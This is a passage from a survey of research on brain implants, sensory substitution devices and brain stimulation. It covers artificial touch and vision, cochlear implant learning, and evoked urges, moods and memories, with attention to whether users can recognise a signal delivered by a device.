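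No simple rule connects the settings to the feeling. At 22 of the 46 working electrodes, the volunteer sometimes felt something on his skin and sometimes felt his arm move. Stronger currents made him more likely to feel movement, but the pulse rate had no clear effect on which he felt. *Human perception of electrical stimulation on the surface of somatosensory cortex* describes a person with a paralyzed arm whose electrodes lay on the brain instead of inside it. For that person, raising either the current or the pulse rate strengthened the sensation, and changing the length of each pulse changed the kind of sensation. An operator trying to produce a particular feeling would have to learn the settings for each person, and largely for each electrode.

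### The same place for years

A sensation is useful as evidence only if it means the same thing from one day to the next. In *Tessellation of artificial touch via microstimulation of human somatosensory cortex*, Greenspon, Shelchkova and colleagues (2023) checked this in three men with spinal cord injuries over two to seven years. They repeatedly sent the same one-second burst through each electrode, and the participant drew on a digital picture of his hand to show where he felt it.

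The location of each electrode's sensation hardly moved over the years. On average, the center of a day's drawing lay between 3.5 and 8.7 millimeters from the electrode's usual center, depending on the participant. When two of the men repeated the task several times in one day, their drawings varied about as much as they had over years, so most of the variation probably came from imprecise drawing. The typical sensation covered 2.5 square centimeters, roughly the size of a fingertip, but some were more than four times as large. These results exclude electrodes whose sensations were too inconsistent to use, which were about a quarter of the electrodes in two of the men and about 60% in the third.

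Stable sensations can still be hard to use. The published version of the study, *Evoking stable and precise tactile sensations via multi-electrode intracortical microstimulation* (Greenspon, Valle and colleagues, 2024), reports that single electrodes usually produced only weak sensations, which participants struggled to locate quickly. Stimulating several electrodes that produced sensations in overlapping areas made the touch stronger and easier to locate. It also let the men use a robotic hand with touch sensors more precisely.

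### Matching a feeling to an object

Besides the location and strength of a touch, people can feel whether an object is soft, rough or cold. Researchers cannot try every combination of stimulation settings to find the ones that feel like a given object. In *Conveying tactile object characteristics through customized intracortical microstimulation* (2025), three men with tetraplegia (paralysis of the arms and legs) searched for the settings themselves. They adjusted the stimulation, without knowing which settings they were changing, until it felt right for a virtual object.

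The men reliably made different sensations for different objects and described them vividly in terms that suited each object. Since anyone looking at a soft object expects to feel something soft, the researchers checked whether this was mostly imagination by later asking the men to match the sensations to the objects without visual cues. The men did this significantly better than chance, and they confused two sensations more often when the objects shared more tactile features. So the current itself conveyed something about the object, though the researchers also concluded that what the men saw contributed to what they felt.

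A current that feels vaguely soft could seem like a particular soft object if the person is looking at one. Someone who controlled both the picture and the current could presumably produce a more specific and convincing experience than the current alone. The study does not show how easily such a combination would fool the men, because nobody tried to deceive them.

### A rubber hand that feels like one's own

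Sight and touch also combine in the rubber hand illusion. A person watches a rubber hand being stroked while someone strokes their own hidden hand in time with it. Many people begin to feel that the rubber hand is theirs. Wheeling's *Researchers Are Getting Closer to Making Prosthetic Limbs Feel Real* describes a version that replaced the strokes on the real hand with current to the brain. The two participants had epilepsy, and doctors had already placed a grid of 64 electrodes on their brains to monitor seizures.

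Whenever the researchers touched a finger of the rubber hand, a linked device stimulated the area of the participant's cortex for the same finger. Participants became more likely to agree that "It feels as if the rubber hand were my hand." When blindfolded and asked to point to their real finger, they pointed closer to the rubber hand than before. The illusion weakened when the stimulation was out of time with the touch, or when it went to the area for the wrist.

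According to Arvid Guterstam, one of the researchers, this kind of stimulation feels "very unlike natural touch", and the participants described a vibration or a light pressure. Yet he found the illusion as vivid as the ordinary one, so a sensation can feel strange and still change how people experience their own bodies.

Presumably neither participant believed that the rubber hand was theirs, and the statement they agreed with describes only how it felt. But the change in where they pointed suggests that their sense of where their own hand was had shifted without their agreement. This is some evidence that part of a delivered sensation's effect does not depend on the person's judgment. It gives little reason to think that writing to the brain is special, however, because stroking someone's real hand with a brush has the same effect.

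Stimulating nerves in the arm can also restore touch, without brain surgery. The review *Control of Prosthetic Hands via the Peripheral Nervous System* describes a 2014 study by Stanisa Raspopovic and colleagues in which a man who had lost his hand had four electrodes implanted in two nerves of his arm. He controlled a prosthetic hand with his remaining muscles. Sensors measured the tension in the hand's artificial tendons, an indirect sign of how hard a finger was pressing, and the system converted these readings into nerve stimulation that he felt as sensations on his missing hand.

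Stimulating the arm nerves produces the illusion of ownership less dependably. Zbinden and Ortiz-Catalan (2021), in *The rubber hand illusion is a fallible method*, stimulated the arm nerves of four people who had lost an arm above the elbow while showing them matching touches on a prosthetic hand. None experienced the illusion. The stimulation felt like tapping, while the original illusion uses stroking, and the researchers went on to investigate whether that was the reason. But the epilepsy patients didn't feel stroking either. A different system, which combined nerve stimulation with light on a prosthetic hand seen through immersive digital technology, did make amputees feel that the hand was theirs, according to Neuroscience News' *Amputees Feel as Though Their Prosthetic Limb Belongs to Their Own Body*. With so few participants, the conflicting results could reflect differences between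 the people as easily as between the methods.

### Grasping twice as fast

The clearest practical benefit of artificial touch appears in a later study by Flesher's team, *A brain-computer interface that evokes tactile sensations improves robotic arm control* (2021). A man with tetraplegia moved a robotic arm through electrodes in his motor cortex, the area that controls movement. He first learned to do this by sight alone. Then the researchers connected sensors in the robotic hand to electrodes in his touch cortex, so he also felt when the hand touched something.

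His median time on a standard set of arm tasks fell from 20.9 to 10.2 seconds, mainly because he spent less time trying to grasp the objects. His average score rose from 17 to 21, and the improvement came within the first four sessions with touch, according to the review *Brain–Computer Interfaces with Intracortical Implants for Motor and Communication Functions Compensation*.

Some of the benefit probably came from the man acting on each touch without stopping to check it by eye. Checking whether every touch was real would have used up much of the time that touch saved. People rely on natural touch in the same way when they pick up a cup while looking at something else. The sensation was still evidence he could check, since he could see the hand and could look down if the grip seemed wrong.

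### Why electrodes are not pixels

The phosphenes that a visual implant's electrodes produce are much less orderly than the dots on a screen, each of which has a fixed place and size and can be lit without affecting its neighbors. Phosphenes get larger toward the edge of vision, as Greenspon and colleagues mention in comparing them with touch. When the electrodes lie on the surface of the visual cortex, their effects can be unpredictable and can differ from one person to another, according to the review *Playing the electric light orchestra*.

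People with a cortical implant called CORTIVIS described flickering, star-like points, some colored and some not. *Clinical Progress and Optimization of Information Processing in Artificial Visual Prostheses* reports that when researchers tried to form a letter from these points, some disappeared and the shape became distorted. Adding electrodes therefore sharpens the picture less reliably than adding pixels would.

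One CORTIVIS participant was a 57-year-old woman who had been completely blind for 16 years. Eighty-eight of her 96 electrodes produced phosphenes, and electrodes less than half a millimeter apart could produce separate ones, according to *Review of brain-computer interface technology in ophthalmology*. After training, she located objects correctly every time in a test, but she could recognize only five letters (I, L, C, V and O), which have simple shapes. Surgeons removed the implant after six months, without complications.

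Other cortical implants have given similar results. Users of Orion, which has 60 electrodes, could locate fist-sized targets and detect a moving bar, according to *Advances in neuroprostheses*. An older prototype used six phosphenes as the dots of a Braille letter instead of trying to form a picture, and its user read the letters with 73% to 85% accuracy. Reading Braille this way is a clear case of judging evidence, because the user has to work out the letter from the dots.

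The largest current effort in people is the Intracortical Visual Prosthesis, developed at the Illinois Institute of Technology. In October 2026 Rush University Medical Center announced that surgeons had implanted it in a third person, with 544 electrodes on 34 stimulators. The team compares the result to seeing the world through the holes of a colander (Laws, 2026, *Scientists test brain implant that could help people with total blindness see*). The device doesn't let people read, recognize faces or do without a cane or guide dog. The trial is testing whether it helps participants with tasks that need some vision, and so far they have used it only in the laboratory.

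Neuralink's Blindsight, meant for the same part of the brain, was still awaiting its first operation in early December (Delgado, 2026, *Neuralink se acerca a uno de los mayores sueños de Elon Musk*). American regulators designated it a "breakthrough" device in 2024. This speeds up their review, but zhangguanghua points out that it does not mean the device has passed that review.

PRIMA, the retinal implant now cleared for sale in Europe, gives a very different experience. *Eye Implant That Restores Vision to the Blind Cleared for Sale* (Landymore, 2026) quotes the company's chief executive, Max Hodak, as saying that one wearer in France finished a 300-page novel and others have done crosswords. Hodak also compared it to looking through a straw, so it is clearly different from healthy sight. Still, someone absorbed in a novel is presumably thinking about the story rather than about what each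 patch of light might be.

### How a strange signal becomes hearing

Cochlear implants show how far this change can go. People who lose their hearing as adults often say that voices through the implant sound robotic or cartoonish at first, and some hear little more than beeps. Over months of daily use, most learn to understand much more speech, and many find that voices sound increasingly normal. Audiologists adjust the device during this time, but much of the improvement comes from the brain learning to connect the new signals with familiar sounds. Music often remains disappointing because the implant conveys pitch only coarsely. People can also learn in this way without electrodes, for example to interpret camera images that a device turns into sound.

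A new user may hear a noise and have to guess that it was the word "bread", while an experienced user simply hears "bread". Interpreting the sound no longer takes conscious effort and happens before the person is aware of anything, as it does in natural hearing. The user can still doubt what the speaker says, but no longer has much occasion to doubt that someone said it. People who got an implant in infancy may never have had to guess, and they have no natural hearing to compare with what they hear.

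Designers want the sensations to feel more natural. When Flesher's team published the grasping results, a researcher said that the sensations were still far from realistic and that every step toward the brain's normal inputs would help, according to the McGowan Institute for Regenerative Medicine's *Sense of touch improves control of robotic arm*. That is surely right for someone who wants to pick up a glass without crushing it. But a user can also recognize from a tingle or a flickering star that a device produced it, and this becomes harder as sensations become more natural and more useful.

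How much a person loses when an implant becomes more realistic depends on what they can still feel, see or hear without it. A deaf person with a cochlear implant and no remaining natural hearing knows that every sound comes through the device, however natural it seems. Knowing this doesn't help them tell a real voice from one that somebody has added to the signal, and a robotic quality wouldn't help either, because both voices would have it. People who have natural and artificial sensations side by side lose more, because they can use an odd quality to recognize which sensations came from the device and might need checking. One of the men in the study by Greenspon and colleagues had nearly normal feeling in his fingertips, where most of his artificial touches also appeared. PRIMA treats a disease that destroys central vision, so many of its wearers still have peripheral vision.

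## Devices that turn one sense into another

A sensory substitution device takes information that one sense normally carries and presents it through another, usually by turning a camera image into touch or sound. Some blind people have learned to perceive with these devices, much as people learn to hear through a cochlear implant, but without surgery. The signal enters through healthy skin or ears, so Bublitz and Merkel would count it as an indirect influence, like speech. Yet some trained users say they stop noticing the buzzing on their skin and are aware only of the objects in front of them. If they are right, a signal can enter through an ordinary sense and still be interpreted before the person is aware of it.

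### Pictures on the back and the tongue

In the late 1960s the neuroscientist Paul Bach-y-Rita and his colleagues fitted the back of a dental chair with 400 small vibrators, in a square about 25 centimeters across. *Seeing with the skin* (White, Saunders and colleagues, 1970) describes how it worked. The user sat in the chair and aimed a television camera at something in the room. Electronics divided the picture into 20 rows of 20 points, one for each vibrator. Each vibrator buzzed only if its point was bright, so a white circle on a dark background felt like a round patch of buzzing.

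Users learned quickly when they could sweep the camera across shapes and someone corrected their mistakes. By the third set of 18 attempts, they could tell a circle, a square and a triangle apart without error, taking a second or less each time. With a fixed camera and no feedback, people were still close to guessing after 60 attempts.

Everyday objects took longer. Seven people blind from birth, who had each spent more than 40 hours in the chair, practiced on about 25 things, including a telephone and a stuffed animal. A new object could take 15 minutes to identify, but by the fifth attempt they often needed less than 10 seconds. They could also describe how objects were arranged on a table, even when one partly hid another. Judging which way a checkerboard tilted was harder. Experienced blind users were right 83% of the time and took 8.4 seconds, compared with 97% and 2.8 seconds for sighted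 people looking at the same coarse pattern on a screen.

The chair was too bulky for daily life, and outdoor scenes easily overwhelmed its users, according to the review *Navigation Systems for the Blind and Visually Impaired*. Later devices stimulated the tongue instead. A camera sends its image to a small grid of electrodes on the tongue, and weak currents stimulate the nerves under each electrode, so the user feels an object's outline as a pattern of tingling. One version, BrainPort, has reached the market. People need about eight hours of training to use a tongue display reasonably well, according to Deroy and Auvray (2012) in *Reading the World through the Skin and Ears*. With touch devices in general, most people can walk around and avoid obstacles within an hour or two.

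The tongue display does not fit neatly into a division between ordinary senses and electrical stimulation. It passes current into sensory nerves, as a cochlear implant does, but from outside the body. Replacing its electrodes with tiny vibrators would probably not change how much control the user has.

### Pictures in the ear

The vOICe, whose capitals stand for "Oh, I see", turns a camera image into sound. It scans each image from left to right, usually in about a second, and then starts again. Higher points produce higher notes, and brighter points produce louder ones. The sound moves from the left ear to the right during the scan, so a white line that slopes upward to the right becomes a note that rises as it moves to the right.

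Unlike the pattern on the chair, this sound does not resemble the shape it represents, so users have to learn a code, which they can do surprisingly well. For *‘Visual’ Acuity of the Congenitally Blind Using Visual-to-Auditory Sensory Substitution* (2012), Striem-Amit, Guendelman and Amedi trained nine adults, eight blind from birth and one from early in life, for an average of 73 hours in weekly two-hour sessions. The participants then took a standard eye test, in which the person says which way the arms of a letter E point.

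Scores ranged from 20/600 to 20/200. A score of 20/200 means identifying at 20 feet what a person with normal sight could identify at 200 feet. Five of the nine participants did better than 20/400, the World Health Organization's threshold for blindness. The best result that Striem-Amit and colleagues could cite for a retinal implant at the time was 20/1000. But the participants took about nine seconds over each letter, and a still letter on a plain background is much easier to make out than a street scene. Deroy and Auvray point out that nobody has shown that users of any substitution device can follow several objects at once, as sighted people can.

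Smartphones have made these devices cheaper and less cumbersome, but according to *A self-training program for sensory substitution devices*, blind people have still not widely adopted them.

### On the skin or out in the room

In a 1969 report by Bach-y-Rita's team, excerpted in *A vision substitution system*, six extensively trained blind people said that the information seemed to come from in front of the camera, not from their backs. Researchers call this distal attribution. White and colleagues found that people described objects in front of them when they moved the camera themselves, but feelings on their backs when it was fixed. The team suggested that people place a sensation in the outside world when it changes in step with their own movements, and otherwise take it to come from within themselves.

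Some users also ducked in alarm when a turn of the zoom lever suddenly enlarged the image, but nothing had come closer. They reacted to the false signal before they could judge it, even though it came through the skin of their backs.

Distal attribution is well known, but the evidence for it is thin. Deroy and Auvray note that it comes mostly from users' own reports, and that philosophers have relied heavily on one account by a user named Guarniero, who was a philosophy student. He wrote that the sensations soon stopped feeling like they were on his back and that objects acquired a top, a bottom and two sides, but no depth. *The Unfolding Space Glove*, which describes a device worn on the hand, reports no clear sign of the effect after two hours of use. People in the early chair studies had trained for 20 to 40 hours, and one for 150, so two hours may have been too short.

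### Perceiving or reading

Bach-y-Rita thought that his users were seeing with their brains. Some philosophers and psychologists have defended a version of that idea. In *Neural Plasticity and Consciousness*, Hurley and Noë start from the fact that activity in a brain area can come to feel different. In people blind from an early age, the visual cortex is active when they read Braille, and a magnetic pulse to it makes them feel that dots are missing or that there are extra ones. Hurley and Noë conclude that how an experience feels depends on how brain, body and world interact, not only on which part of the brain is active.

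The psychologist Kevin O'Regan holds a similar view, which implies that users of substitution devices come to perceive objects by learning how the signal changes as they move. If a shape on the skin grows when they approach and slides away when they turn, as a visible object would, they can perceive the object through it. Briscoe (2015), in *Bodily Action and Distal Attribution in Sensory Substitution*, disputes the emphasis on action and argues that the perceptual system infers the most likely cause of the signal from all the evidence it has. On either account, users don't have to work out consciously that an object is there.

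Deroy and Auvray think that substitution is closer to reading. A child learning to read already understands speech and learns a visual code for the same words. Someone learning the vOICe likewise already knows what a bottle or a right angle is, and learns to identify it from sounds. This would explain why people learn new objects faster when the objects belong to a category they have practiced on, and why the skill is fragile and can collapse, leaving the user with what Deroy and Auvray call "mere noise".

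Their account suits the vOICe, whose code is largely arbitrary, better than it suits the chair, where a circle in the picture is also a circle on the skin. They acknowledge that the comparison with reading works best for devices like the vOICe. People using the chair also ducked, which readers don't do when they see the word "rock".

Brain scans have not settled the dispute. Trained users often show activity in the visual cortex, but that doesn't mean they see. Deroy and Auvray describe a study in which Ron Kupers and colleagues applied magnetic pulses to the visual cortex of people trained on the tongue display. Three of eight people blind from early in life, and one of five who lost their sight later, felt something on the tongue. None had felt this before training. So the same pulse to the same area can produce different sensations depending on what a person has learned.

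### How easily a user could doubt the signal

These writers' theories have different implications for doubt, though none of them set out to explain it. If substitution becomes perception, a false signal should seem like an object in the room. The user would doubt it only for some further reason, such as reaching out and touching nothing. Moving the camera would be another good test, since a false object that didn't shift correctly should stop seeming to be out there. A computer that tracked the camera could defeat this test by shifting the object to match.

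If substitution is like reading, a suspicious user can check an object feature by feature. Readers can stop at an odd word and go through it letter by letter, and Deroy and Auvray suggest looking for whether users similarly return to individual features when they meet unfamiliar objects. But they also predict that users will overlook small errors in familiar patterns, just as readers often miss the mistake in "jugde". On this view, a small change to a familiar scene would be harder to catch than an invented object.

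Skilled reading is also hard to stop. Pesnot Lerousseau, Arnold and Auvray (2021), in *Training-induced plasticity enables visualizing sounds with a visual-to-auditory conversion device*, tested whether the same is true of the vOICe. They asked sighted people to recognize four sounds, each made from a line at a different angle, while a screen showed a line they were supposed to ignore. Before training, it made no difference whether the line matched the sound. After three hours of training, 16 people recognized 92.7% of the sounds when the line matched, 92% when there was no line, and 87.5% when the line didn't match, so the mismatched line interfered with recognition.

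Pesnot Lerousseau and colleagues conclude that trained users cannot help processing the sounds partly as they process images. An untrained control group showed no such effect, although the difference between the groups fell just short of statistical significance. The trained users still knew they were listening to sounds, and they rated the experience as much more like hearing than seeing.

Even if using these devices is like reading, a user has less to doubt than a reader does. Someone who reads that the bank is closed can understand the sentence and suspect the writer of lying, but someone who recognizes a closed door through the vOICe seems to perceive the door itself, with no writer to suspect. Deroy and Auvray acknowledge this limit to their comparison, since readers recognize words while users of the devices recognize things.

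### A flash that means yes

A few laboratories have instead used brain stimulation to send signals that people read. In *Conscious Brain-to-Brain Communication in Humans Using Non-Invasive Technologies* (Grau, Ginhoux and colleagues, 2014), a person in India imagined moving their hands or feet, and a cap of electrodes recorded which. A computer emailed the result to France, where a robot held a magnetic coil over a second person's visual cortex. In one orientation, the coil's pulse made the recipient see a flash, which stood for 1. With the coil turned 90 degrees, the pulse produced no flash, which stood for 0.

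The team sent the words "hola" and "ciao" in this way, at about two bits a minute. They encoded each word in 20 bits and sent seven copies to correct for errors, so each word took more than an hour. The receivers said aloud whether they had seen a flash. They could not have read the words from the flashes alone, because the researchers had scrambled the bits and only unscrambled them afterward. Hildt (2015), in *What will this do to me and my brain?*, therefore slightly overstates the receivers' role when she writes that the process involved active deciphering. Her main point still holds, that they knew a message was arriving and did not mistake it for a thought of their own. She contrasts this with an imagined device that transfers memories, whose user could not tell the new memories from the old.

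*Playing 20 Questions with the Mind* (Stocco, Prat and colleagues, 2015) gave receivers more to do. The sender thought of an object from a list of eight, and the receiver, about a mile away, chose three questions to ask about it. The sender answered by looking at one of two flickering lights, which a computer identified from the electrical activity of the sender's brain. The receiver then got a magnetic pulse, which was strong enough to make them see a flash if the answer was yes and too weak to do so if it was no. Five pairs found the right object in 72% of games.

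In half the games, a piece of plastic held the coil too far from the head to cause a flash. The questioners found the object in only 18% of these games, close to the 12.5% expected from guessing. They could interpret the flashes and knew there would be such games, but couldn't tell which ones they were, because a missing flash meant "no" in the code and a broken connection looked just like an answer.

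The best evidence that people can judge such signals comes from *BrainNet* (Jiang, Stocco and colleagues, 2019). In its Tetris-like game, which Zohny and colleagues used as an example, two senders use flashes to advise a receiver about a falling block. Software supplied the false signals by reversing one sender's advice in 10 of the 16 turns.

Groups made the right choice 81% of the time, against 50% for guessing. As the game went on, the receivers' choices followed the reliable sender more closely, while their agreement with the unreliable one showed no similar rise. They had learned to discount a signal delivered straight to the visual cortex, much as people learn to discount unreliable advice. The conditions made this easier, because the screen showed whose signal was arriving and the receivers found out after every turn whether the block had fitted. Jiang and colleagues also had to pool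 the five groups to measure the learning.

The effect of the pulse depends on which part of the brain it reaches. In the earlier experiment that Rao described to the National Academies workshop, published as Rao, Stocco and colleagues (2014), *A Direct Brain-to-Brain Interface in Humans*, the pulse went to the area that controls movement, and the receiver's hand moved. The receiver had no signal to interpret and, as Stocco and colleagues point out, felt no desire to move the hand.

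Where a signal enters the body does not always determine whether the person has a chance to judge it. A person can interpret and judge a flash produced in the cortex as they would a word, while a buzz on the back can make someone duck before they judge it. The flash is the stronger example, because a person who ducks can still decide a moment later that nothing was there.

### Taking the device off

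A user can stop the signal from a substitution device within seconds by taking off the headphones or removing the display from the tongue. Users have to remove a tongue display to eat or talk. Some implants also have outer parts that come off, but the electrodes stay in the body.

Other people can also check the signal these devices produce. A friend can put on the headphones and hear what the user hears, and the researchers with the dental chair watched its pattern of vibration on a screen. But when an implant stimulates someone's visual cortex and they see a flash, nobody else can see it. A technician could record every pulse the implant delivered but would still have to ask the person what it felt like.

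Taking the device off does not undo the training. The people in Pesnot Lerousseau and colleagues' experiment were listening to prepared sounds, without a camera, when the lines on the screen disturbed them. Someone who had learned the code that well might keep linking such sounds to shapes wherever they heard them.

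## Stimulation that changes mood, urges and intentions

Electrical stimulation of the brain can make people see flashes of light or feel a touch on the fingertip. It can also make them want to raise an arm, find the doctors in the room very funny, or feel ready for a struggle. People can resist if they notice the change and suspect the device, but someone who mistakes a mood caused by the device for their own has no reason to.

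Most of the evidence comes from people with severe epilepsy. Before surgeons remove the tissue where seizures start, they pass small currents through electrodes on or in the brain, usually for a few seconds, and ask the patient what happens. The surgeons use the results to decide which areas to spare. The patients are awake and know about the stimulation, so it should be easier for them to attribute its effects to the electrodes than it would be for someone who suspected nothing.

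### Movements that patients disown

The neurosurgeon Wilder Penfield operated on many awake patients in Montreal from the 1930s onward. When he made a patient's hand move by stimulating the motor cortex, he often asked the patient about it, and by his account the answer was always "I didn't do that. You did." Patients who made a sound under the electrode told him he had pulled it out of them. They noticed the effect at once and explained it correctly, but could not prevent it.

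The supplementary motor area, on the inner surface of the frontal lobe, helps prepare movements. According to *From Freedom From to Freedom To* (Bonicalzi and Haggard, 2019), patients can regard movements evoked by stimulating this area as their own, while movements evoked from the primary motor cortex may seem imposed from outside. A movement may therefore feel more like one's own if the current acts on its preparation as well as its execution.

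### Urges and wishes to move

Fried, Katz and colleagues (1991), in *Functional Organization of Human Supplementary Motor Cortex Studied by Electrical Stimulation*, tested 299 sites in 13 patients while they named pictures on cards. Stimulation had an effect at 129 sites, and at most of these it produced visible movements. At 15 sites, in four patients, it instead produced an urge to move or a feeling that a movement was about to happen, without any visible movement.

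One patient felt an "urge to move right leg inward" at 4 milliamperes (mA). At 5 mA, the same pair of electrodes rotated the patient's right shoulder. Such complete mismatches were rare, but this one suggests that an urge is not always a weak version of the movement a stronger current would cause. The patients could also feel and report an urge without acting on it, so they still had some control over their actions at these currents.

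The parietal cortex, further back, helps to predict what a movement will feel like. For *Movement Intention After Parietal Cortex Stimulation in Humans*, Desmurget, Reilly and colleagues (2009) stimulated the brains of seven patients during awake surgery, three in the parietal cortex and four in the premotor cortex, according to the British Psychological Society. Stimulating the right parietal cortex made patients want to move their left hand, arm or foot, while stimulating the left parietal cortex made them want to move their lips or talk. They used words such as "will" and "desire" without prompting, according to National Geographic's *Electrical stimulation produces feelings of free will*.

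Stronger current produced a false belief. At 5 mA one patient felt a desire to lick his lips. At 8 mA he thought that he had moved his mouth and spoken, and he asked what he had said, but the researchers detected no muscle activity. Patients stimulated in the premotor cortex did move their mouths and limbs, but firmly denied having moved.

These patients seem to have felt more ownership of their wishes than Fried's patients did of their urges. *Impaired awareness of motor intention in functional neurological disorder* contrasts the feeling of "wanting to move" produced by parietal stimulation with the uncontrollable "urge" produced by stimulating the supplementary motor area. But *Free will debates* points out that nobody tested whether the patients could tell an evoked intention from one of their own. Someone can truthfully say "I wanted to move my foot" and still have noticed that the wish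 arose for no apparent reason.

The evidence is also thin. According to *Illusory Sensation of Movement Induced by Repetitive Transcranial Magnetic Stimulation*, one of Desmurget's patients had a tumor near the stimulated site, which may have reorganized the surrounding brain. Liljenström (2021), in *Consciousness, decision making, and volition*, calls the effects hallucinations of willed movement and warns against drawing conclusions from them about ordinary decisions. Urges may be rare even in the area Fried's team studied, since a later series of 452 stimulations there produced only two urges without a movement. Fried and colleagues thought earlier researchers had missed these urges because they appear only at currents just below the level that causes movement, and because patients may not mention a feeling when everyone is watching for a twitch.

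### Finding a reason to laugh

The best-known wrong explanation came from A.K., a 16-year-old. Fried, Wilson and colleagues (1998) found in *Electric current stimulates laughter* that weak current to a small area of her left frontal lobe made her smile, while stronger current made her laugh infectiously. She also felt amused. The area was less than an inch square, according to Discover's *The Biology of . . . Humor*. Whenever Fried asked what was making her laugh, she named whatever she was looking at, according to The Independent's *The secrets of mirth control*. When she was looking at the medical team, she said, "You guys are just so funny, standing around like that."

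If the current made everything seem funnier, the doctors probably did look funny to A.K., and she was describing that accurately rather than making up a reason. She was mistaken about the cause, since the doctors had presumably been standing there in the same way before the current came on. The question may have contributed too, because asking someone what is making them laugh invites them to look around for something.

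Bijanki, Manns and colleagues (2019), in *Cingulum stimulation enhances positive affect and anxiolysis to facilitate awake craniotomy*, stimulated the cingulum, a bundle of nerve fibers deep in the brain, in three people with epilepsy. This lifted their mood and reduced their anxiety without making them drowsy. One young woman explained her reaction better than the earlier patient did. Discover's *In a New Experiment, Scientists Used Jolts of Electricity* quotes her as saying, "I'm kind of like smiling because I can't help it." The stimulation later kept the first of the three patients calm enough during brain surgery for doctors to stop her intravenous sedatives.

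A patient who recognizes that the current has cheered her up could still be influenced by that mood and agree to something she would have refused an hour earlier. In *Probing the happy place*, a commentary on the study by Bijanki and colleagues, Mills points out that they did not report how the stimulation affected mental functions that depend on nearby areas, and calls for precise tests of decision-making.

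### Resolve, euphoria and anger

In 2013 the neurologist Josef Parvizi and his colleagues described two patients who felt worried but also determined, confident and motivated when current reached the anterior midcingulate cortex, a region on the inner surface of the brain. One compared the feeling to being in a car, heading toward a storm and needing to find a way out, according to Live Science's *Human Perseverance Linked to Brain Region*. Asked whether the feeling was good or bad, a patient called it "more of a positive thing like: push harder, push harder", as quoted in PAAIA's *Josef Parvizi Discovers the “Will to Persevere” in the Brain*. HealthDay's *Could Electrical Brain Stimulation Boost Perseverance?* reports that neither patient felt it when the researchers stimulated a spot 5 millimeters away or only pretended to stimulate.

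The patient knew the storm was only a comparison. The current made the patient feel ready to face trouble, but no trouble in particular. Outside a hospital, a person in that state might apply the feeling to something like a dispute at work, much as A.K. found something to laugh at.

In *Acute Effects and the Dreamy State Evoked by Deep Brain Electrical Stimulation*, Lai, Langevin and colleagues (2020) studied two combat veterans without epilepsy. Both had electrodes in the amygdala, a structure involved in emotion, as an experimental treatment for post-traumatic stress disorder. The researchers raised the stimulation from 0 to 5 volts in steps. The men, who generally did not know the settings, described how they felt as the test went on.

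One man became euphoric at 3 volts on the right side and the other at 2 volts on the left. The first also saw vivid scenes, including his elementary school and a woman showing him her ceramics, but he stayed aware of the hospital room throughout. He wondered aloud, "are they probing my brain?" When the examiner asked whether he could turn the images off at will and concentrate, he said yes.

Higher settings were mostly unpleasant. At 4 volts the second man wanted to punch something, and at 5 volts he slammed his fists into the bed. Lai and colleagues note that this resembled the outbursts that came with his flashbacks. He had experts and monitors around him, but at home he might well have mistaken the same anger for a symptom of his illness.

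### Thoughts that interrupt and memories that may be false

Stimulation occasionally produces thoughts too. In *Intrusive Thoughts Elicited by Direct Electrical Stimulation during Stereo-Electroencephalography* (2016), Popa, Donos and colleagues found this in three of 52 patients, at currents between 0.25 and 3 mA. The electrodes were in the prefrontal cortex, which helps to control thinking, or in the fibers beneath it. One woman was listing words in a category when the idea of leaving replaced the word in her mind. A man had a thought that seemed "to come from nowhere". In a later trial he had another that he couldn't remember, though he said it might be embarrassing to say aloud. A third patient felt as if someone were erasing his thoughts and replacing them.

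All three stopped the task they were doing, and none tried to act on the thought. They clearly experienced it as an intrusion. The researchers had not chosen what any of them would think, so this was far from implanting a selected belief.

Stimulation can also evoke apparent memories, which might seem to carry more specific content. In 1934 Penfield stimulated the right temporal lobe of a 14-year-old girl, J.V., who cried out that people were yelling at her for doing something wrong. When questioned, she said she could hear her mother and brothers. Penfield came to believe that such stimulation replayed a stored record of the past. In *Brain stimulation and elicited memories*, Sjöberg (2022) develops a rival explanation, proposed by the psychologist Ulric Neisser in the 1960s, that patients construct many of these "memories" on the spot.

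On Sjöberg's account, the current first produces a vague impression. Penfield stimulated a part of J.V.'s brain next to the area that processes sound, so she may have heard something like voices. She then tried to make sense of them, and the questions may have helped her decide whose they were. She and Penfield took the result for a memory. People make similar mistakes without electrodes when they misjudge where an idea came from.

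Several findings fit this account. Reports of remembered voices and music come almost entirely from sites close to the auditory cortex. In a controlled experiment, Fried and other colleagues showed patients faces and lines, then asked them to pick out the ones they had seen. Stimulating the superior temporal gyrus, the region where Penfield had stimulated J.V., made patients more likely to pick out faces or lines they had never been shown. If stimulation had improved recall, patients should have made fewer mistakes.

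However, researchers have reported flashbacks in about 112 patients, and some become more detailed as the stimulation gets stronger. At 7 volts, one participant in a trial with Alzheimer's patients recalled helping a man find something on his property, and at 10 volts added that it had happened at night around Halloween. The extra detail could be better recall or a more elaborate invention. Sjöberg concedes that nobody can tell which without independent records of what happened.

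If he is right, an electrode can contribute to a specific false memory even though the current determines very little of its content, because the patient and the questioner supply the rest. Someone who controlled both the current and the conversation could then influence the content much more than someone who controlled only the current.

### How often people feel anything

These effects are less dependable than striking quotations make them seem. Two studies from 2026, both by teams that included Parvizi, better show how often stimulation has any effect a person can report. *Causal Mapping of Bodily Awareness and Mesoscale Circuit Organization* (Lyu, Allen and colleagues, 2026) examined 660 sites in 63 people, using an average current of 5 mA. The sites were in the cingulate cortex and the precuneus, a neighboring region further back.

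Patients reported nothing when about 64% of the sites were stimulated. Another 15.6% produced simple sensations or movements in a particular part of the body, and 12.7% produced what Lyu and colleagues call complex experiences. These included a feeling of floating in space, and a sense of foreboding along with feeling able to meet a challenge. The remaining sites mostly caused dizziness, blurred vision or something the patient couldn't describe. Sites that produced an effect were often only millimeters from sites that didn't, and stronger current did not explain the difference. The data included some of the team's earlier cases, so this study doesn't independently confirm the 2013 finding about perseverance.

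Lyu and colleagues discarded reports that coincided with a seizure or with abnormal electrical activity after the stimulation. They also required an effect to return when they repeated the stimulation and to grow with the current. In sham trials, they followed the same procedure without delivering current, and they discarded any effect that a patient also reported in those trials. They counted only three sham reports in 1,837 trials, so expectation seldom made patients in this setting imagine an effect.

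Parvizi, Quabs and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Architecture of the Human Insula Revealed by Causal Intracranial Mapping*, applied similar rules to the insula, a fold of cortex involved in pain and emotion. Stimulation produced a report at 51% of the sites tested in 50 people, usually of touch, pain or warmth. Only 11 pairs of electrodes, in five people, produced an emotion, mostly anxiety. All 11 were toward the front of the insula, while stimulation further back could cause pain but did not make anyone anxious.

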